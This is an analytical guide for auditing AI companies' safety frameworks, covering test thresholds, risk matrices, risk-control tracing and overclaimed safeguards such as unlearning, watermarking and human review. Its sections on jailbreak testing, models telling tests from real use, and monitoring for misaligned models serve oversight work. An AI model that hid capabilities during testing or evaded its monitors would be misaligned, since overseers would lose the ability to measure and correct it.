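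A test that allows no failures can also reject good filters. A filter that fails 0.5% of the time is well within the limit, but it would get through 299 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time. The company can fix this by running more trials and allowing some failures. With 2,000 trials and up to 12 failures allowed, the same filter would pass nearly 80% of the time, while a filter that fails 1% of the time would still have less than a 5% chance of passing.

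The arithmetic holds only if the trials are independent and the company runs the test once. If a tester takes ten requests and rewrites each thirty times, the company may learn little more from the 300 results than it would from ten. Even with a filter that failed 1% of the time, a company that could quietly start again with new requests after each failure would have about an even chance of a clean run within fourteen attempts, so an auditor needs to see every run.

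The most serious weakness is that the 299 requests may not resemble what real users send. A filter might stop every plainly worded request but miss 40% of those that a user spreads over a long conversation. If the test contains no long conversations, the filter will pass without a failure. But if such requests make up 5% of real weapons requests, its actual failure rate is 2%, twice the limit. Running 3,000 trials of the same kind would still miss these failures and would make the company more confident in the wrong result.

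Developers know about this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* describes testing the new model on anonymized conversations with its predecessor to try to make the tests more realistic. OpenAI calls the method imperfect because users' behavior drifts over time and a test cannot fully recreate the range of situations in which people use a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, so it paused access to the model.

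Attackers are harder to sample than ordinary users because they look for whatever the test left out, and they can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 200 attempts would have an 87% chance of getting through at least once. A 1% limit per request is therefore much weaker than a 1% limit per determined attacker. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex, it took about ten hours to build a jailbreak that worked on roughly 78% of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 tries at each. For attackers, it may be better to base the threshold on effort, for example by requiring that five skilled testers fail to find a general jailbreak in 200 hours.

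### What an auditable threshold has to state

An auditor can determine whether a model has crossed a threshold only if the company has decided several things in advance. The wording in this table is invented.

| What the threshold has to state | Wording that an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Every condition and exception, in the clause that creates the duty | "This applies to all models, including those designed for coding." |
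| What the company will test | "Each product that users can reach, including new modes of an existing model." |
| The measure, and which direction is worse | "The share of answers that are lies. Higher is worse." |
| The sample and the pass mark | "At most 12 failures in 2,000 new requests, drawn by an outside tester from the past month's traffic." |
| What happens if the evidence is unclear | "If the company cannot rule out the capability, the safeguard applies." |
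| Who decides, and by when | "The head of safety records a decision within five working days of the test." |
| When a result expires | "After three months, or when the company releases a new version." |
| Why this number answers this risk | "Above this rate, our analysis puts the yearly risk over our tolerance." |

Following this pattern, OpenAI could have committed to completing a Safeguards Report on misalignment before more than 100 employees use any model for which it cannot rule out High capability in cybersecurity. It could still have argued in the report that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but the Safety Advisory Group would have had to assess that argument and the proxy tests behind it. An auditor could have checked whether the report existed by the time the 101st employee used the model.

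OpenAI has since adopted a rule of roughly this kind for its own research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model "of Sol capability or higher" uses tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An auditor could compare the time of each alert with the time of each pause. But "Sol capability" needs a named test before anyone can apply it to a model that is better than Sol at some tasks and worse at others.

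A rule that applies the safeguard in doubtful cases will sometimes apply it to harmless models, which costs money. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A company can accept that expense, but probably not a year-long pause whenever it is in doubt.

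## Missing risk matrices and mitigations not tied to risks

A company could fix every trigger in its framework and still not know which control to build first. Its engineers might have time this quarter to harden the servers that hold its model weights or to improve its filter against weapons requests, but not both. OpenAI's High and Critical levels wouldn't help it choose, because they rank a model's abilities within a single risk area and can't be used to compare a High rating in biology with a High rating in cybersecurity.

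Many industries make such comparisons with a risk matrix, a table that rates risks by bands of likelihood and severity. Analysts place each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour shows the risk's priority. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes the matrix as a screening tool for deciding "which issues need treatment first" and which can wait. Analysts can also place each risk twice, once without the company's controls and once with them. If theft of the weights is still in a red cell after the company has spent its security budget, managers have to find a better control or openly accept the risk.

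A framework without a risk matrix or an equivalent doesn't specify an order of priorities or how much risk remains. For example, OpenAI's framework lets the company's leadership accept residual risks, but an outsider can't tell whether that means a one in a million chance of disaster or one in fifty. An auditor might therefore recommend adding a matrix, but some risk analysts think that would make the company's decisions worse.

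### A larger risk with a lower rating

In the best-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) calculated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. They can also give a smaller risk a higher rating than a larger one.

Suppose, for example, that a company uses a three-by-three risk matrix. It scores probability and severity from 0 to 1, puts the cut-offs at one third and two thirds, and measures the size of a risk as probability times severity. It has two hypothetical risks to rate. A support chatbot might leak customer records, with probability 0.68 and severity 0.35. Thieves might copy the model's weights, with probability 0.32 and severity 0.99.

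| | Severity below ⅓ | Severity ⅓ to ⅔ | Severity above ⅔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability above ⅔** | Green | Yellow: records leak | Red |
| **Probability ⅓ to ⅔** | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| **Probability below ⅓** | Green | Green | Green: weights stolen |

The theft's product of 0.32 is a third larger than the leak's 0.24. But the theft is green and the leak is yellow, so a manager who dealt with yellow risks first would put off the larger risk.

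Cox proved that a three-colour matrix of this size must use these colours if it meets three modest conditions, even though the colours may look badly chosen. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the proof. First, every red risk must be larger than every green one. Second, a risk that grows in both probability and severity must not jump directly from green to red. Third, risks of equal size should share a colour, at least at the red and green extremes. No matrix can give all risks of equal size the same colour, because they lie along a curve while the edges of the cells are straight.

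Recolouring the bottom right corner yellow would give the theft the same rating as the leak, but it would also wrongly rank a risk with probability 0.01 and severity 0.99 above one with probability 0.6 and severity 0.3. The second risk is eighteen times larger when probability is multiplied by severity.

When colours are assigned as Cox requires, green risks range in size from 0 to 0.33, yellow from 0.11 to 0.67 and red from 0.44 to 1. Yellow overlaps with both green and red, so colour reliably identifies the larger of two risks only when one is red and the other is green. If risks were spread evenly over the table, only about one in eight random pairs would contain a red risk and a green one.

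Cox warns that matrices can be "worse than useless" when severe risks tend to be unlikely and likely risks tend to be mild, which is probably true of most lists of AI risks. Suppose a company lists four risks. Two have a size of 0.285, one with probability 0.3 and severity 0.95 and the other with those figures swapped. The other two have a size of 0.2, one with probability 0.4 and severity 0.5 and the other with those figures swapped. In the table above, both larger risks are green and both smaller ones are yellow. Managers who started with yellow would address both smaller risks before either larger one, which is worse on average than choosing the order at random.

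Real standards can produce the same result. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example that Cox and colleagues based on an American military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The standard would rate the small spills as a medium risk and the large one as high, even though the small spills total 52.5 pounds a week.

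Analysts can also disagree about which cell a risk belongs in. Krisper gives the example of the safety standard for car electronics. One of its exposure classes covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next covers those an average driver meets once a month or more, so it is unclear where a situation that occurs six times a year belongs. Krisper says a borderline choice like this can halve the effort of developing a product, which gives engineers a reason to choose the lower class. An AI company would have a similar incentive if a red rating delayed a launch.

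### Can a better matrix avoid this?

Defenders of matrices mostly accept the mathematics. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, argues that matrices help workshop participants stay on topic and focus on the highest priorities, and that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. He also objects that Cox's paper uses a poor table of consequences and doesn't properly describe its levels of likelihood. Both points are reasonable, but better descriptions would only reduce disagreement about which cell a risk belongs in. The theft of the weights would still be rated green even if everyone agreed on 0.32 and 0.99. As for the benefits of discussion, Cox found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions.

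Engineers can describe the levels much more specifically than most matrices do. In a comment on the Eight to Late article, Glen Alleman described a crewed spaceflight programme that defines five levels on each axis in engineering terms for each class of risk, such as propulsion. A board then gathers data on each risk, and nobody multiplies scores. An AI company could similarly define its levels for theft by who could copy the weights, from any engineer acting alone to a state agency with inside help.

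A designer can also change the width of the bands. The bottom row of the table above covers probabilities from one in three to one in a billion, and most catastrophic AI risks would probably fall in it. The UK's National Risk Register avoids this by making each likelihood band five times as high as the one below.

Suppose a company uses bands that grow tenfold on both axes, and rates each risk by adding up its steps along the two axes. A risk could still outrank another that was up to ten times larger, but no more than that. Two risks in the same cell could differ by a factor of up to a hundred. This is precise enough for a first sorting of risks that differ by factors of thousands, but not for showing that a risk is below 1% a year.

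Cox's reversal depends on measuring risk as probability times severity. A company might reasonably give severity more weight than that, because it worries more about one disaster that kills ten thousand people than about ten thousand accidents that kill one person each. The green rating for the theft would then be even harder to defend.

*Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a more thorough fix for the matrices that agencies use to issue public warnings. Forecasters estimate the probability of each level of severity and derive the warning level from those probabilities, so they can later check the warnings against what happened. An AI company would find it harder to check its forecasts of catastrophes, which it hopes will never happen. It could still score its forecasts of smaller events, such as attempted break-ins.

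### Estimating the risk of theft directly

Krisper recommends giving up matrices and estimating the quantities directly. Suppose a company's analysts put the yearly chance of a serious attempt on its weights at 20% to 60%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 2% to 10%, and the chance that a stolen model then causes more than $500 million of damage at 5% to 30%. Multiplying the low figures gives a risk of 0.02% a year, and multiplying the high figures gives 1.8%.

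The two results differ by a factor of ninety, but in many matrices both would go in the cell for rare and catastrophic events. If the company's tolerance is 1% a year, as in the fictional example from Campos and colleagues, the analysts can see that they don't yet know whether the risk is acceptable. They can also see that a control that halved the chance of a successful attempt would bring the top of the range down to 0.9%, below the tolerance.

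Multiplying all the high figures together exaggerates the range, because the inputs are seldom all at their worst at once. In Krisper's method, a computer draws many random combinations from the ranges and plots the chance of exceeding each size of loss. Managers can then compare that curve with the losses they are willing to accept. Krisper concedes that the method can't reveal a scenario the analysts forgot, but a matrix can't either.

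These percentages are guesses. Nobody has a record of past thefts of frontier models that would show how often they lead to disaster, and a figure like 0.9% can look much better founded than it is. But an analyst who puts theft in the "unlikely" row is also guessing, and readers of the matrix can't see the guess or argue with it. Ranges at least show how unsure the analysts are. If the range runs from far below the tolerance to far above it, the company should say so rather than pick a figure in the middle.

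An auditor shouldn't treat a missing matrix as a fault in itself. A framework with explicit tolerances and estimates for each scenario doesn't need one, although managers may find it a useful summary. A matrix would give a framework with no estimates a rough order of priorities, but the company could then spend years defending the colour ratings. An auditor who finds a matrix should ask for the probability behind each row, and for the cost and likely effect of each proposed control. Cox argues that companies can't allocate resources well on the ratings alone. A cheap fix for a yellow risk may prevent more harm than an expensive one that barely reduces a red risk.

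### From a risk to its control and back

Even a good risk estimate is of little use if nobody can say which control is supposed to reduce the risk. An auditor must be able to trace the connection starting from either the risk or the control. The table below traces one risk, theft of model weights. All the entries are invented, but the first row draws on a published control for access to AI systems.

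| Scenario | Control | Owner | Evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief logs in with an employee's password | Staff need a hardware key and a role that permits access | Security administrator | Role settings and login records | The thief also steals the key |
| An employee copies the weights | Two people approve each export | Head of infrastructure | Export log, matched with approvals | Two employees work together |
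| A state agency tampers with a server before delivery | *None* | *None* | *None* | All of it |
| *None stated* | Staff take a yearly course on responsible AI | Head of training | Attendance records | *Nobody can say* |

The tampered server is an orphan risk, one the company has named but not given a control. The yearly course is an orphan control because it has no stated risk. An auditor who tested only whether controls operate would miss the tampered server, and might well give the course the best mark in the table because its attendance records are complete.

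A company can deal with an orphan risk by adding a control or by recording that a named manager has accepted the risk. For an orphan control, the auditor should ask what would go wrong if the company stopped it, because the answer may be a real risk that the company forgot to record. Some controls work by supporting others. A confidential channel for reporting concerns, for example, can reveal failures in the export log, the weapons filter or any other control. The company should record that the channel supports those controls rather than invent a single risk to match it.

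The first row draws on a published control from *The Unified Control Framework* by Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025), who work for Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software. The paper links 42 controls to about 50 risk scenarios, so a user can start from either a control or a risk. Its entry on access control lists five actions, from writing an access policy to reviewing it regularly, along with the evidence to keep and the staff involved, but it has no field for the risk that remains.

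Eisenberg and colleagues assume that each linked control reduces its risk by a non-negligible amount that depends on the case. This is sensible for a general catalogue, but it means a link is not evidence that a control is strong enough. For example, they link the control "implement AI alignment validation system" to the risk of an AI system pursuing its own goals. The link is clear, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to build such a system.

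Summaries of coverage can also hide gaps. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a list of risks for AI auditors, compares its categories with 18 other frameworks and standards. In its summary table, a framework gets credit for a whole category if it closely matches any one item in that category, so a framework could cover one kind of security failure, miss the rest and still appear to cover security. Even under this generous rule, only frameworks written for AI agents strongly covered the risks from agents.

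### Which of 831 mitigations name a risk?

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025) collects 831 measures from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025, including the International AI Safety Report, a draft of the European code of practice and California's vetoed SB 1047. The researchers tried using language models to extract the measures, but the models sometimes omitted, merged or made up measures, so people did the extraction and made the final classification decisions.

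The researchers also recorded whether each document links its measures to risks. Seven do so explicitly, two only mention risks in the wording of some measures, and four have no such links.

| How the document links measures to risks | Documents | Measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly | 7 | 539 | 65% |
| Only through the wording of measures | 2 | 221 | 27% |
| Not at all | 4 | 71 | 9% |

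The table overstates traceability because the researchers coded whole documents, and a document with explicit links may still contain measures that are not linked to a risk. An earlier version of the study, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), reported that many measures did not specify which type of risk they were for. The researchers said this matters in practice because an organisation worried about misinformation needs different measures from one worried about dangerous capabilities.

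The coding can also be too harsh. The framework by Campos and colleagues is among the four with no links, although its whole method is to derive the strength of a control from the size of a risk. It explains how a company should make the links but doesn't provide a finished list.

Most of the 831 measures concern organisation and process. Saeri and colleagues put 127 under testing and auditing and 125 under risk management, but only 9 under aligning models with human intentions. These counts depend on how finely each document divides its advice, since the UK government's guide supplied 170 measures and the American standards agency's supplied 203. They don't show which measures matter most or which companies use.

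Sixteen measures, including "avoiding hype", "testimonies to policymakers" and "safety culture", fitted none of the 23 subcategories. These are not necessarily orphan controls, because the researchers sorted measures by type, and a measure of an unusual type can still address a real risk. Avoiding hype, for example, may keep a company's customers from trusting a model with work it can't do. If that is the purpose, the document should say so, and someone could then check the company's advertisements for claims that its tests don't support.

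### Risks that governments name and leave

Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) looked for the opposite problem on a larger scale in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. With CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they classified over 950 documents in its AGORA archive of AI laws and policies. They compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest. According to CSET, the documents most often covered failures of governance, security flaws in AI systems, and lack of transparency. They least often covered the welfare of AI systems, risks from several AI agents interacting, and the devaluation of human effort.

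Six documents is a small sample for choosing and checking a classifier. The researchers later warned, on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, that the model did not classify "governance failure" well enough to support the finding about it. The model tended to mark a risk as covered wherever a document used the language of governance. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (April 2026) announced an expansion to more than 1,000 documents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation is still under way.

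Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used these classifications to study 684 federal documents from 2020 to January 2026. They distinguished documents that only mention a risk from those that describe clear measures against it, usually in a paragraph or more. These are some of their results:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | With clear measures |
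|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them | 332 | 73 (22%) |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 (33%) |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 (43%) |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 38 | 10 (26%) |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Several AI agents interacting | 9 | 1 (11%) |

The category closest to theft of model weights is security flaws and attacks, which 259 documents mention without describing clear measures. Hung and colleagues describe documents that tell an agency to draw up a roadmap for security flaws but give no criteria for assessing it. For each of the 24 risks, at most half of the documents that mention it describe clear measures.

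Many of these are probably not true orphans. The sample includes bills that never became law, and a bill that funds research may mention a risk only to explain why the research matters. The archive also leaves out general laws, so a document on AI in banking can seem to have gaps that ordinary banking rules already fill. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat thin coverage as proof of poor regulation. Their scoring may also favour longer text, since a one-sentence ban on buying a certain system could score lower than a page of procedure that achieves less.

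*Most AI governance doesn't govern* compares 21 policies and laws with a list of 29 risks. Its author scored each pair from 0 (the text doesn't address the risk) to 3 (it includes enforcement), and the average was 0.64. The scores are one person's judgment, and the average is hard to interpret because few of the texts were meant to cover all 29 risks. Anthropic's policy, for example, scored 2.3 for alignment and control but 0.3 for economic risks, which it isn't meant to manage. An orphan risk is a more serious finding than a low score, because the document itself identifies the risk but includes no mitigation for it.

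### Tracing weight theft through three public texts

Auditors often encounter the same few public texts because companies cite them as the basis for their own controls. None of the three below contains enough information to complete every column of the table on weight theft, but their drafters left these gaps for different reasons.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), also known as AI 600-1, is the American standards agency's guide to generative AI. It defines twelve risks and suggests actions against them, and Saeri and colleagues count it among the documents with explicit links between the two. Its "information security" heading covers both the theft of a model's weights and the risk that a model helps criminals hack other people's systems. If an action carries only that label, an auditor can't tell which of these risks it is meant to address.

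The guide doesn't set a level of acceptable risk, and it leaves out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. These omissions aren't mistakes, because NIST wrote the guide for voluntary use and expects each organisation to apply its own risk tolerance and priorities. NIST also warns that the science of measuring AI risk is immature, which makes risks hard to estimate. The fair target for criticism is a company that says it follows NIST but can't produce the risk tolerance, owners and evidence that NIST left it to supply.

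ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. A company can hire an outside body to certify that it complies. Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls on matters such as AI policy, impact assessment, data quality and event logs, but none deals specifically with the theft of model weights.

That isn't necessarily a gap, because the annex is a reference list. The main text requires a company to assess its own risks, choose controls for them, compare its choice with the annex and add whatever is missing. The company must then write a "statement of applicability" that justifies each control it has included or left out. Eisenberg and colleagues complain that the standard is too high-level for managing the risks of a particular use of AI. This is a fair description of the annex, though they also have a more detailed product to offer.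 The standard is strict about the process but leaves most of the content to the company, so a certificate alone doesn't show whether the company considered theft of its weights. An auditor should therefore ask for the statement of applicability and the risk assessment behind it.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee released in September 2025, comes closest to setting an order of priorities. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the framework grades risks at five levels, from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on where and how widely people use a system, and on how intelligent it is.

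A system's use, intelligence and scale are sensible guides to how much harm it could do, and most of them are easier to establish than a probability. But none of the three changes when a company adds a safeguard. A hospital could install a filter, restrict access and have a doctor check every answer, and all three would stay the same. A grade based on them can therefore help a regulator decide which systems to examine first, but a company would need another measure to show how much risk remains after its controls.

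The framework is also general guidance, and more specific requirements appear in separate standards. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services, took effect on 1 November 2025. According to SESEC, the standards committee is also developing a standard for classifying and grading AI applications. An auditor checking a Chinese developer's controls should start with those standards and use the framework to see which risks they are meant to address.

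## Techniques credited with more than they can do

A company can link a control to a risk without showing how much the control reduces that risk. Companies and governments often credit a technique with more than the evidence shows it achieves.

Overclaiming takes three forms. A company may list a research direction as a control, for example by writing that it "uses interpretability to detect deception" when its researchers are still studying whether they can. It may describe a partial measure as a guarantee, for example by saying that a filter "prevents misuse" when it stops 95% of weapons requests. Or it may generalize a result beyond the test conditions, as when it tests a filter only on English questions and then claims that it works in every language.

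Companies are finding it harder to avoid overstating what their test results show. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

A research direction presented as a control belongs under the framework's goals. A technique presented as a guarantee needs a measurement of how often it works. A result applied beyond the conditions in which it was tested needs either a new test or a statement of where it holds. Machine unlearning, watermarking and human review are useful, but claims about them often need one of these corrections.

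### "We removed the dangerous knowledge"

Machine unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to handle dangerous pathogens, while keeping the rest. In one common method, engineers train the model so that its internal response to text on the dangerous subject becomes noise. A second term in the training objective penalises changes to how the model handles ordinary text.

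Unlearning works well when judged by a simple test. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used it on a small model. The model's score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only one point.

A model that no longer answers questions about a topic after unlearning may still hold the knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tried to bring back facts that several methods had supposedly removed, and recovered 88% of the original accuracy. They did this without giving the models a chance to relearn those facts, so the facts must still have been in the weights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning on news articles and books. The models kept 21% of what they were supposed to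 forget, and 83% after quantization, a compression step that many people routinely apply before running a model.

Leaving the material out of the training data seems to work better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts on biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. These models resisted later training on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text on the subject, more than ten times as much as models treated after training could withstand. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt. They were also far smaller than frontier models, so a company that cited this result as evidence about its flagship model would be overclaiming.

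Much depends on who can alter the model. A customer who reaches it through a company's website cannot retrain it, and for that customer unlearning is a reasonable extra obstacle. Someone who has downloaded or stolen the weights can. With invented details, the evidence would support something like this:

> We train the model to stop answering questions about dangerous pathogens. Its score on our test fell from 64% to 31%. Random guessing would score 25%. This training makes misuse harder for people who use the model through our service. We do not rely on it against anyone who has the weights.

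### "Users will know when content is AI-generated"

In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House they would develop robust mechanisms "to ensure that users know when content is AI generated", such as watermarking. A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator adds to its output and a detector can find later.

For text, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) set out a simple version in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model picks each token, software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" part and the rest, and nudges the model towards green. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green and a text of T tokens contains G green ones, the detector computes

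z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With γ at one half, ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. A text with 130 has a z-score of about 4.2, and fewer than one in 50,000 ordinary texts would score that high by chance. A 20-token text with the same proportion has 13 green tokens, and about 13% of ordinary texts that length have at least that many. The method therefore works well on an essay but is nearly useless on a one-line message. It is also weaker where the model has little choice of words, as in a list of capital cities.

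Google uses a more elaborate scheme of this kind. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) tested it on nearly 20 million live responses from Gemini, Google's chatbot, and found no significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked responses. This is good evidence that watermarking needn't make the text worse, but it is little evidence that later readers will know where the text came from.

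Watermarking can identify AI-generated images only if the generator adds a mark, the mark survives, and someone checks for it. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in 38%. Kassis and Hengartner (2025) tested image watermarks against deliberate removal, and even the most durable was detectable in at most 43% of the images afterwards.

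The low coverage matters most when a detector finds nothing. Suppose half of 1,000 images come from AI and 40% of those carry a readable mark. The detector flags 200 images and passes 800, of which 300 are from AI. A user who takes "no watermark found" to mean "real" will be wrong about more than a third of the images that pass.

A company could defend a narrower promise:

> Our tools add a watermark that our detector can usually find in unaltered images and long, unaltered passages of text. A positive result is good evidence that the content came from our tools, but a negative result is not evidence that a person made it.

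### "A human reviews every decision"

Governments tend to require human review when they want to use fast algorithms but avoid their mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that call for such review and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and are poor at telling which is which. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because they give agencies a reason to adopt flawed algorithms, since a person is supposedly there to catch the errors, and leave that person to take the blame.

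Later experiments mostly support the first objection. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. When the recommendations strongly favored one racial group, participants followed them up to about 90% of the time. Without a biased recommendation, they showed little racial preference.

Training may not be enough to stop reviewers from relying on faulty AI advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of instruction on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half of them saw sound advice from a chatbot on six cases. The other half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six, and their diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower after adjustment. The trial was small, and diagnosing a patient with AI advice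 differs somewhat from approving an automated decision. But these doctors were working in their own field, and most policies on human review can't count on reviewers having that expertise.

Even fairly good reviewers can introduce more errors than they correct. Suppose an agency's software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong. If reviewers overturn 70% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones, they correct 350 errors and introduce 475.

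| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the software | 500 | 150 |
| Right decisions that a reviewer made wrong | 0 | 475 |
| Total errors | 500 | 625 |

Review might still be worthwhile here if the errors it removes are much worse than the ones it adds, for example if it saves 350 people from wrongful eviction but makes 475 others wait an extra week. But the agency can't know that unless it measures both rates, which it can do by slipping cases with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary work.

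An auditor should also calculate how much time reviewers have for each decision. A reviewer who makes 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each, and some of them require a phone call.

Green would require the agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the kind of oversight it proposes. The public would then get a say. The agency is the right party to bear this burden of proof. In the example above, it could report that reviewers overturned 70 of 100 wrong test decisions and 5 of 100 right ones last quarter, at 60 cases a day, but it could not claim that human review ensures accuracy.

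### Low risk, but for which reason?

Overclaiming is harder to spot when the conclusion is probably true. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that its models act against people's wishes in high-stakes settings. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated that risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made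 them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they may have missed evidence that the company holds elsewhere. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

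To see why the reason for a low rating matters, break the risk into three factors:

risk = P(model is able) × P(it tries, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if it tries)

If the first factor is one in a thousand, the risk is at most one in a thousand, even if the model is thoroughly misaligned and the monitoring never catches anything. The low total is therefore no evidence that the monitoring works. If the next model raises the first factor to one half, the risk depends almost entirely on the other two factors, which METR thought Anthropic had not established.

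An auditor should therefore give a control no credit for a risk that would be just as low without it. The auditor should also record why the risk is considered low and what would invalidate that conclusion. If the risk is low because the model lacks a capability, the conclusion no longer holds once a newer model has it. A conclusion based on effective monitoring might last longer, but no one has shown that the monitoring works.

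METR has reached similar verdicts before. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low, partly because of the limits of Claude Opus 4. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

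Anthropic's conclusions have held up better than its arguments for them, which is somewhat reassuring about the models in question but offers little reassurance about later ones.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All fourteen people on board died. Fuel had most probably reached an exposed part of a very hot air duct. BAE Systems had finished the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence in 2005.

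Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger, but that this one was full of errors. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" when it presented the work as complete. The ministry's project team accepted it without proper scrutiny, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, also signed off.

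He traced much of this to a shared belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some thirty years. People who already believed this saw the safety case as paperwork to support it, and did not look very hard for ways the aircraft could catch fire.

Anthropic's report is a much better document than the Nimrod safety case. Its limitations section includes the possibility that models "might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe", and Anthropic invited outsiders to criticize the report. But the reasoning in the two documents has a similar structure. A record without disaster can result from good controls, luck, or conditions that have not yet tested the controls, and a safety case has to show which. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would look for danger instead of arguing for safety.

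### Do frameworks imply unreasonable confidence?

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes a broader charge against the companies. It covers the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the latest of which dates from March 2025. They wrote it for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably be a disaster, but the views are their own.

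Their complaint is that the companies list the dangers they can foresee, guard against those, and treat the rest as small enough to ignore. A company should instead estimate the chance that it has failed to anticipate a dangerous capability, failed to detect one, or failed to contain it, and then state how much risk is left. None of the five frameworks sets out a process for producing such estimates. (The missing numbers also cost these companies marks in SaferAI's gradings.)

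Any auditor could use one of their techniques, which is to insert the words that a company left out. Anthropic wrote that a safety standard "is appropriate for all of our current models", and they add "we believe". Google DeepMind wrote of models "reaching" a danger level, and they change this to models "assessed as" reaching it. These additions distinguish what a model can do from what a test showed it doing. A test gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, so a company that treats a low score as an upper bound has no allowance for capabilities the test missed.

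Anthropic undertook to make a compelling case that it had overlooked no threat carrying substantial risk, but in the same document it left out highly persuasive AI because nobody understood it well enough. Collman and colleagues point out that not understanding a risk doesn't show that the risk is small.

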